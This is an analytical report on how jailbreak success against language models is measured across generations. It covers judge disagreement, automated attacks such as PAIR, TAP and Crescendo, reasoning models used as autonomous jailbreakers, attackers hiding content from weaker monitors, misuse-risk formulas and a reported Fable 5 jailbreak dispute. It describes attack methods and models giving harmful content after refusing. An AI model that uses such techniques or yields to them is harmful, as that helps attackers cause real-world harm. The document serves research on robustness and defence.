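The StrongREJECT row appears to cover only 314 of the replies. Accuracy is a poor guide because a judge that never finds a successful jailbreak (first row) still agrees with people on 77.9% of this set.

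JailMeter's lead may not hold under other conditions, because its inventors built the dataset and chose the definition of success. Mu reran six judges on the replies in that dataset, using an uncensored Qwen model wherever a judge needed a language model. JADES, which scores each part of a request separately, was the most accurate, followed by StrongREJECT at 93.0% and then HarmBench's classifier. JailMeter ranked below all three.

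The language model inside a judge can therefore matter as much as the rubric. JailMeter's accuracy fell from 97.27% to 91.21% when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini. Huang and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT with GPT-5.1, the most capable model they tried as a judge, and it no longer identified any successes correctly. They suggest that a more capable model applies a strict rubric even more strictly. A tester who routinely upgrades the judge to the latest model could cause a sharp fall in measured success rates even with the same rubric.

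Huang and colleagues then used the small version of JailMeter to score 11 attack methods against four Llama and eight GPT models. Attacks generally succeeded less often against newer models, most clearly within the same model family. Several attacks also had much lower success rates than in their original papers, often because they rewrote the request so heavily that the model answered a different question.

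The same judge scored every model, so a change of judge can't explain this trend. However, only two of the 11 methods are multi-turn: Crescendo, and JSP, which splits a request into fragments across several messages. JailMeter judged both by the final reply alone, and the downward trend is for the 11 methods as a group. The trend also probably stops well short of GPT-6 Astra, because the newest GPT model that Huang and colleagues discuss is GPT-5.1, which they used as a judge.

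A bigger problem is that the team prepared the attacks with Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, so they may work less well on newer models. The small judge was also trained on replies from those two models and might miss successes when a newer model replies in a different style. Each method was tested on only 60 requests, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The results support the view that newer models resist old attacks better, but they provide little evidence about attackers who adapt.

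### Re-checking the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, June 2026) compared two successive Claude models, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of automated attack. PAIR rewrites a message after each refusal, TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites, PAP makes one attempt at persuasion, and h4rm3l disguises the request with fixed templates. None of these attacks is built around a long conversation, so the study is better evidence about judges than about multi-turn attacks.

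One model scored the replies during the attack. Five models from different companies then re-checked every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that at least four of them confirmed. For Opus 4.8, 54.4% of the apparent successes were confirmed for TAP, 55.2% for PAP and 15.5% for PAIR. For Fable 5, the figures were 59.9%, 54.1% and 29.6%.

In the PAIR tests, Franco confirmed 333 successes in 4,346 attempts on Opus 4.8, a rate of 7.7%. If those were 15.5% of the successes the first scorer flagged, the first scorer's rate would have been about 49%. For Fable 5, the same calculation gives about 16% before re-checking and 4.7% after it. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the success rate would therefore have fallen by a factor of about 3 under the first scorer, compared with about 1.6 under the panel. The PAIR tests covered different parts of the request list for each model, so neither ratio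 is a clean measure of progress.

For TAP and PAP, all three models received the same requests. Franco kept each judge's verdict, so the results can be recalculated under any voting rule.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
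| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, so its improvement over Opus 4.8 doesn't depend on how strict the panel is. Strictness does change how Fable 5.1 compares with Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 looks slightly better if one or two votes are enough, but three times as bad if the vote must be unanimous. Most of the drop between the last two rows probably comes from one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attempts, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%.

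Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from not replying. It returned text in only 56.1% of attempts across TAP and PAP, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.74% and 10.13%. An attacker who gets no reply has still failed, so the overall improvement is real, but it seems to come from blocking more attempts rather than giving safer answers. Under PAP, Fable 5 did better even among the attempts it answered.

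The results for Fable 5.1 are less certain because Franco used a newer attacker against it and, for TAP, a different first scorer. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the replies that scorer flagged, which may mean the scorer was stricter and missed more real successes. The panel can't recover those successes because it reviews only flagged replies.

A panel of judges can also agree on the wrong answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human labels, found requests on which several judges almost always agreed with one another but not with people. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the judges it tested were only slightly more accurate than chance. This test was harder than normal use because another judge had already flagged every reply in the set.

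Franco hasn't had people check the verdicts at scale, but read a small sample of the unanimous ones. In about a fifth of these cases, the model began with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. A keyword judge would have missed these successes, so keyword judging, the oldest method, can undercount successes as well as overcount them.

### Judge drift beside the differences between generations

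Changing the judge can easily affect the measured success rate more than changing the model. On the JailMeter replies, the success rate ranged from 8% to 42% depending on the judge, even after excluding the highest and lowest results. That set leaves out explicit refusals, so the spread would be smaller in an ordinary test that includes them. If nine in ten replies were refusals that every judge recognised, the range would be 0.8% to 4.2%, but the highest rate would still be about five times the lowest.

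Under Franco's main rule, the success rate fell by 3 points, or about half, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Someone who scored Opus 4.8 by the most lenient rule and Fable 5 by the strictest would report a thirteenfold improvement, from 10.39% to 0.82%. With the rules reversed, the rate would appear to triple. Three of the four differences in Cisco's pairs were also 5 points or less. Only large changes, such as Amazon's 21-point fall, would clearly exceed the effect of a moderate change of judge. Developers do change judges between models, as Anthropic did when it updated its graders for self-harm conversations.

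The best remedy is to store complete transcripts and have one frozen judge score the old and new ones together. The judge should be an open-weight model with a fixed prompt and settings, because hosted models can change. Souly and colleagues released a small downloadable version of StrongREJECT partly for this reason. Human raters should also label a sample of replies from each generation, since a frozen judge can still make different errors on different models.

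Rescoring can't undo the first judge's influence on the attack. If a false positive from that judge ended a conversation, nobody knows whether the next message would have worked. Testers can reduce the problem by continuing after the first apparent success, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request.

Outside researchers can't rescore some of the early results. Scale AI's public collection of human jailbreaks from 2024, for instance, omits the models' replies. Testers who can't publish their transcripts could still store them securely and rescore them whenever they change judges.

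## Whether more capable models resist better, and whether attackers keep pace

Extending the trend to future models would be risky even if a single, unchanged judge had scored every model since 2024. People who do this usually assume that models get better at seeing through manipulation as they become more capable, for which the evidence is mixed, and that attackers will stay about as good as they are today, which is almost certainly wrong.

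### Capability and robustness across models

A more capable model should be better at detecting when a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions is building towards instructions for a weapon. But it can also follow an elaborate role-play that would confuse a weaker model. The UK AI Security Institute adds that an attacker may be able to communicate with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't decode.

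To see whether capability helps overall, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how often a selection of attacks succeeded against them. People had written the attacks for the public contest on AI agents that the institute ran with Gray Swan. The comparison gave an *R*² of 0.097, where:

*R*² = 1 − (variation left around the fitted line) / (total variation)

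The *R*² between GPQA scores and robustness is 0.097, where 0 means a straight-line fit doesn't help predict robustness and 1 means the fit is perfect. Predicting a model's robustness from its GPQA score therefore reduces the typical error by only about 5% compared with guessing the average for every model, since √(1 − 0.097) is about 0.95.

The correlation behind this figure is √0.097, or about 0.31, which is weak but imprecisely estimated. The contest involved 22 models. If the comparison covers all of them, and the more capable models were slightly more robust, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.65. That range is consistent with either no link between capability and robustness or a moderate one.

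The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. Cisco's results for closed models fit that explanation. Conley and Chang found that multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. Both gaps, about 12 points each, exceed the margin of error even if each conversation counts only once. Model size also didn't predict robustness among the open-weight models that Young attacked.

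Turning on reasoning halved the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, which shows that a model can resist better by thinking about the request. But the experiment compared the same model with reasoning on and off, so it doesn't show that more capable models resist better by default.

A model's capability also affects how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. *StrongREJECT*'s tests in 2024 suggested that jailbreaks tend to make models less competent. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five models and found that this loss shrinks as models become more capable. A newer model could therefore be jailbroken less often and still be more useful to an attacker each time it is.

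### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future*, published by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, launched a much larger comparison, a Safety Index covering 56 models. The company plots both the index and the models' refusal rates against its measure of their intelligence.

The index combines five evaluations into a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with refusals weighted more heavily. One of the five, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions. Even if the current attacks are multi-turn, the overall score combines them with direct requests and harmless questions, so it doesn't measure multi-turn resistance.

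Another problem with the plot of safety against intelligence is that Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' interfaces, where filters can run, but ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup reflects what a motivated attacker faces, but it could make intelligence and safety appear linked when they are not.

Suppose every model refuses 70% of harmful requests by itself, however intelligent it is, and filters raise the rate for closed models to 90%. If the closed models are also more intelligent on average, a plot of refusal rate against intelligence will slope upwards even though intelligence makes no difference. Comparing closed models only with other closed models, and open-weight models only with other open-weight models, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because closed models also differ in their filters.

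### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing* that some safety benchmarks may mostly measure general capability. A developer could then train a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done any safety work, which the paper calls safetywashing.

To find out which benchmarks are vulnerable to it, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests. They used the first principal component of those scores, the weighted combination along which the models differed most, as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their safety ranking, with higher always meaning safer.

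| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning about deliberately misleading text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with altered wording | 65.5% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that add an optimised string | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting templates collected from the internet | −31.4% |
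| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by a model | −42.8% |

More capable models did slightly worse on all three jailbreak tests in the table, so a fall in jailbreak success is unlikely to be just a side effect of capability, at least for models like these. The tests therefore avoid the safetywashing problem that Ren and colleagues warn about. Because the tests used HarmBench requests, the safetywashing argument doesn't apply well to HarmBench, although Conley and Chang use it against popular single-turn benchmarks, including that one.

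The negative correlations are weak evidence that capability makes models less safe. With 26 models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, and only TAP's correlation exceeds that. The models ranged in size from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and the smallest may have appeared safe because they couldn't write a harmful answer. All the attacks were single-turn and prepared in advance.

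### Reasoning models as attackers

Attackers can use better models too, so the assumption that they do not improve is harder to defend. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B). They gave each model one set of instructions and left it to run the conversations.

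Each attacker tried to get nine target models to help with 70 harmful requests, with ten turns per request for each model. Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. On a sample of 100 replies, the judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own.

| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker succeeded |
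|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

The other two targets were Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

The paper's abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests worked for at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. A success rate of about 9% per conversation would be enough to produce that result if the conversations were independent and the requests equally hard. The table is more informative, showing that only two requests worked against Claude 4 Sonnet even though four attackers tried all 70.

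The attackers' success rates also varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its own strategy, and sometimes dropped its attacker role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Two control experiments support the idea that the jailbreaks succeeded because of the attacking models. When the targets received the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave replies with the top harm score to only 4.28% of them. When DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, was the attacker on a sample of requests, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score.

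Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success, but a single non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3, is weak evidence for that. Qwen3 235B can reason, yet its targets' replies had an average harm score of 0.55, lower than the 0.885 for DeepSeek-V3 on the smaller sample. Reasoning seems to help some attackers a great deal, but a model that can reason isn't necessarily an effective attacker.

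The paper warns of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models makes earlier ones easier to jailbreak. This is plausible, but the experiment compared models from 2024 and 2025 at a single point in time, so it doesn't measure a change over time. Defenders can also respond by adding a fixed safety reminder to every message the target receives, which cut DeepSeek-R1's successes to 5 of 900 replies on a sample of ten requests. The team didn't test how often the reminder would make a model refuse harmless requests.

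### Success and the gap in capability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied attackers and targets together in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the trained refusals from 22 open-weight models so that they would act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings. The 29 targets ranged from small Llama models to OpenAI's o3. Three of the four attack methods (PAIR, TAP and PAP) were single-turn, and the fourth, Crescendo, was multi-turn.

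For each pairing, they took 50 HarmBench requests, allowed up to 25 attempts per request and kept the result of the most successful method. They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. To compare scores, they used the logit, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

logit(*p*) = ln[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ]

If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *m*, the capability gap is *δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*m*). The median relationship across the targets, leaving out four that fitted poorly, was:

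logit(success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

When the attacker and target have equal scores (*δ* = 0), the predicted success rate is 31%. The attacker needs a lead of about 0.46 to reach 50%. If the target leads by 1, the rate falls to about 7%.

Panfilov and colleagues used the relationship to forecast how well human attackers will do, treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8%. The formula gives this person a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that human testers will become less effective as models become more capable than people.

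That forecast is fragile. The best attacking model in the study scored only 62%, so the forecast for humans extrapolates well beyond the attackers tested. It is also too sensitive to small differences near the top of the exam. Raising the target's score from 95% to 97% cuts the prediction from 11% to 5%, although a few badly written questions could account for those two points. People can also learn from one successful attack and reuse it on other requests, which the four methods don't capture.

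The relationship is only indirect evidence about multi-turn attacks. With a similar budget of attempts, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, though it did better on the more robust targets, so the fitted line mostly describes whichever single-turn method worked best. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Crescendo's original success was due in large part to using GPT-4 as the attacker.

#### Why the two studies disagree about capability

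Panfilov and colleagues found a close link between target models' capability and their robustness, with an *R*² of 0.83 compared with the institute's 0.097. They describe their result as consistent with that of Ren and colleagues, who also reported negative correlations. But Ren and colleagues scored the share of attacks that failed, so their negative correlations mean that more capable models were easier to jailbreak, the opposite of what Panfilov and colleagues found.

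Part of the disagreement with the institute may come from the choice of models. A link is easier to see across models that range from very weak to very strong than across similar ones. This probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because if the slope and scatter were the same in both studies, the institute's models would have to span about one-seventh as wide a range of capability to lower *R*² from 0.83 to 0.097.

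Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety-focused system prompt, which removes some differences between developers. They left four early Llama models out of the fit. Those four were much more robust than their capability predicted, but later Llama models lost some of that extra protection even as they became more capable.

Results for newer models suggest that capability isn't the main influence on how well frontier models resist attacks. The fitted line could hardly explain why two models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* held up while two others broke easily. On that line, the target's exam score would have to rise from, say, 80% to 99.5% to cut the same attacker's success rate from 90% to 1%. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra resisted their trained attackers better than GPT-5.4 did, as the line would predict, but OpenAI had also changed the safety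 training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of capability and safety training.

Specially trained attackers are another difficulty, because their exam scores may badly underestimate how well they jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues note that such attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. *TROJail* (2025) found that its attackers also worked on models they hadn't trained against, especially after training against more robust ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they would work on newer models.

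### Three curves that a trend could describe

Let *S*(*a*, *m*) be the success rate of attackers from year *a* against models from year *m*. A trend can be measured with the attackers fixed, the models fixed, or both advancing. The table uses the fitted relationship from Panfilov and colleagues to show how much the results could differ. Attacker and target both start with a score of 80%, and each side that advances moves to 90% and then 95%.

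| Curve | Start | Advancing side at 90% | Advancing side at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker, newer models | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| Newer attackers, old model | 31% | 65% | 87% |
| Both advance together | 31% | 31% | 31% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the scores are outside the range of the study's attackers. But they show how the same progress in AI can make jailbreak success fall sharply, rise sharply or stay flat.

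Most comparisons between generations measure how models' resistance changes when the attacker stays the same. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, explains that using the same model to write the attacks against every target means that differences in the results reflect the targets and not the attackers. Gray Swan's tracker takes the same approach. This design is right for finding out whether models have improved, but it is too optimistic as a forecast because it leaves out the attackers' progress.

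There is much less evidence on how attack success changes as attackers improve. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) tested a weaker and a stronger attacker against the same six targets, using the same judge throughout. Both attackers were Mistral models from February 2024, so the comparison is between sizes, not generations. Panfilov and colleagues come closer to comparing generations, because their attackers span several. They found that an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, and was most closely related to its scores in subjects such as psychology. Attacker improvement is the trend that matters for open-weight models, because a downloaded copy stays the same. FAR.AI's attacks already succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least 98% of the time, so better attackers could barely raise that rate.

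Forecasting attacks on the latest commercial systems requires the third curve, which tracks current attackers against current models, and hardly anyone has measured it. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of the time experts needed to jailbreak two systems comes closest. The experts could use the attacks and tools available at each date, so the 40-fold increase in time suggests that defenses against biological misuse were improving faster than attacks, at least for that pair of systems. Gray Swan's contests also tested current models against current attackers, but the requests differed each time.

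OpenAI trains its attacker, GPT-Red, against defenders that improve alongside it, and wants it to work against next-generation models it hasn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to GPT-Red shows that a defender can outpace an attacker, at least one it has trained with.

The fitted relationship also helps to show what a forecast of the third curve would require. If *b* stands for the constant, which was −0.79 in the fit, then from one year to the next:

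change in logit(*S*) = 1.73 × (change in *δ*) + change in *b*

When attackers and models improve equally on the logit scale, *δ* doesn't change and the first term is zero. The trend then depends only on *b*, which reflects safety training, filters and new attack methods. Panfilov and colleagues estimated *b* at only one point in time, so their work can't show how it changes.

Repeating Panfilov and colleagues' grid every year, with old and new attackers against old and new models, would measure all three curves at once. This would need more conversational attacks than the original, continued access to closed models that developers normally retire, and attacker models that do not refuse the task. Panfilov and colleagues could remove refusals only from open-weight models, so a similar grid may leave out each year's most capable attackers.

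## What the record implies for forecasts of misuse

Repeating that grid every year would measure how often attacks succeed, but not how much harm follows, because testers choose which attacks to include and count a success as soon as the model gives a forbidden reply. For instance, the 157,308 breaks in Gray Swan's totals came from contestants.

Testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

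### From a broken safeguard to actual harm

A rough way to connect the two is to multiply the things that all have to happen:

extra harm per year = *N* × *B* × *H* × *R* × *D*

- *N* is the number of people who seriously try to misuse the model.
- *B* is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards within their budget of time, money and accounts.
- *H* is how much the answers raise their chance of having a workable plan or tool, compared with what they could have managed without the model.
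- *R* is the chance that everything else goes right, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
- *D* is the damage if it does.

Jailbreak tests provide evidence only about *B*, and even that evidence needs converting, because the tester fixes the number of attempts and a real attacker doesn't stop at that number.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a similar breakdown for nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with AI at various benchmark scores. In seven of the nine scenarios, the leading AI systems of the time raised the expected harm, and no single factor explained the increase. More capable AI can therefore raise *N* and *D* as well as *H*, for example by drawing in people who would otherwise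 never have tried.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The nine experts who estimated one scenario disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of that difference is inevitable, since a probability can't exceed 1. But better jailbreak tests would still narrow a forecast of misuse only a little, because if estimates of *N* differ tenfold, so does the forecast, even if *B* is measured precisely.

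There is little evidence about *N*. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade, and that biology experts judged some of the replies "dangerously accurate". A count of questions doesn't distinguish people who intend to poison someone from novelists or worried parents.

There is better evidence about *H*, at least for biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95% confidence interval). In terms of probability, that would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%, or a 1% rate to about 4.5%. A feasible protocol is a long way from a finished weapon, though AISI's internal studies found that novices with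 a model's help can also succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

#### Safeguards as lost time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, replace the chance of a bypass with the time it costs. Suppose an attacker who has spent time *t* with an unprotected model has a chance *p*(*t*) of causing large-scale harm. If jailbreaking adds a delay *E*, the attacker reaches the same chance only at *t* + *E*:

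*p*(protected, *t* + *E*) = *p*(unprotected, *t*)

Someone who has ten weeks and spends four of them getting past the safeguards is no more likely to succeed than someone who spends six weeks with an unprotected model. To get the annual risk, a developer averages this chance of success over the amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the model's contribution.

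Clymer and colleagues count only projects of more than two weeks as serious attempts. AISI's 40-fold increase brought the time an expert needs to seven hours, which is less than a tenth of two working weeks and would hardly deter an expert. The calculation requires the delay for a novice, but AISI gives no figure for that.

### What a tenfold gain in robustness buys

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November update of GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan put the chance of a break on a chemical request at 1.4% per attempt. Suppose a successor cut that to 0.14%. The repeated-attempts formula gives the chance of at least one success, again assuming independent attempts and equally hard requests:

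| Attempts | Break rate 1.4% | Break rate 0.14% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 1.4% | 9.5-fold |
| 100 | 76% | 13% | 5.8-fold |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 75% | 1.3-fold |

A tenfold gain in robustness cuts success less than sixfold for an attacker who makes 100 attempts, and much less for one who makes 1,000. If 900 out of 1,000 attackers make ten attempts each, 90 make 100 and ten make 1,000, the number who succeed falls from about 196 to 32. But the ten most persistent attackers' share of the successes rises from 5% to almost a quarter. If persistent attackers are also more skilled and determined in other ways, as seems likely, harm will fall by a smaller proportion than the number of successful attackers.

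#### One jailbreak for everyone

The calculation assumes that each attacker starts from nothing. A universal jailbreak undermines that assumption, because whoever finds one can share it with everyone else. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds a universal jailbreak. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 0.1% chance of finding it. But if 10,000 people make 100 attempts each, at least one of them is almost certain to find it, and after that the break rate for ordinary attempts hardly matters.

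Let *u* be the share of the time that a working universal jailbreak is in circulation. An attacker who tries at a random moment then gets through with probability:

*B* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]

With *u* at 10% and 100 attempts, the tenfold gain in robustness reduces *B* from 78% to 22%, or about 3.6-fold. With *u* at 50%, the same gain reduces *B* from 88% to 57%. How quickly the developer makes repairs can matter as much as the break rate, and no standard jailbreak benchmark measures repair speed.

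Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure, in which all safeguards suddenly become useless. In their example, risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time even with full access to the model. A developer that fixed the flaw or restricted access within a month would therefore act in time. They describe their simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A month would be too slow to stop a cyberattack that takes days, and they leave such fast-moving harms as an open question.

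### How risk can rise while success rates fall

A newer model may be harder to jailbreak and more useful to whoever manages it. If nothing else changes, the risk depends on *B* × *H*, so it rises from an old model to a new one when:

*H*(new) / *H*(old) > *B*(old) / *B*(new)

For risk to rise, the help an attacker gets from each bypass has to grow faster than bypasses decline. For the attacker with 100 attempts, the chance of a bypass fell from 76% to 13%. If the old model's answers raised the chance of having a workable plan by one percentage point and the new model's raise it by ten, the expected increase goes from 0.76 to 1.3 percentage points. Risk has risen by more than two thirds, although the new model is ten times as robust.

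In cybersecurity, the help may be growing about that fast. AISI measures the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was every eight months. Doubling every 4.7 months is 5.9-fold growth in a year, which would just cancel a 5.8-fold fall in bypasses over the same period.

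That comparison assumes that help grows in proportion to task length, which it probably doesn't. A model that can handle tasks twice as long won't double everyone's chance of success. *H* can't grow forever because it is a difference between two probabilities, but the damage per attack could.

GPT-6 Astra improved in both robustness to jailbreaks and hacking ability. OpenAI found it more resistant to multi-turn attackers than its predecessors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also found and exploited several zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Successful runs also cost substantially less, although the price per unit of text was the same. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. These results can't establish whether a jailbroken Astra poses more or less risk than a jailbroken Sol, because the gains in robustness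 and hacking ability have no common scale.

### The weakest adequate model

An attacker doesn't have to use the best-defended model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until they succeed, give up or attract attention. On this argument, the security of the whole ecosystem depends on the weakest frontier model that attackers can access.

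Suppose two models are equally useful to an attacker, who has a 13% chance of getting past one and a 95% chance of getting past the other. An attacker willing to try both succeeds about 95.7% of the time. If the developer of the more resistant model reduces its 13% to 1%, that figure drops only to 95.1%. With gaps this wide between developers, further work by the leaders would then barely reduce the attacker's chance of success.

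The argument is weakest in assuming that the models are equally useful to an attacker. An attacker who wants to do something that only the most capable models can do gains nothing from a less capable one, however easy it is to jailbreak. Strong defences at the frontier therefore still matter for the newest capabilities, at least until other models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that they will, because the cost of building a system with any given capability falls quickly. It argues that good safeguards on the leading models can delay cheap and broad access. This delay creates what it calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when attackers can use it in practice. During that time, defenders can fix software and governments can prepare.

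#### How long the buffer lasts

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so safeguards on closed models can delay misuse only until open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

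The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, AISI asked again.

AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump it saw in April 2026 from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There are signs that this will take longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps, though Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten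 tries. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

Suppose a leading closed model has a new hacking capability and an open-weight model matches it after five and a half months, giving every attacker access. If an attacker has a 76% chance of bypassing the closed model's safeguards before then, the average chance of access over the first year is 89%. A tenfold gain in robustness per attempt lowers the bypass chance to 13%, but the yearly average falls only to 60%, a reduction of about a third. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from what defenders do in those five and a half months, and a poorly defended closed model could shorten that period.

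The four-to-seven-month figure applies only to cybersecurity. AISI says it can't be carried over to other capabilities, so the buffer for biology could be quite different. Patching software and stockpiling vaccines also take very different amounts of time.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a single jailbreak led to two of the world's most capable models being offline for more than two weeks. The people involved disagreed about whether anyone had gained anything from it.

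Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

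Anthropic gave its account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter hadn't detailed the security concern, but Anthropic understood that it involved a jailbreak. The company described the technique as amounting to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop.

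Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had written the report that worried the government. They had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

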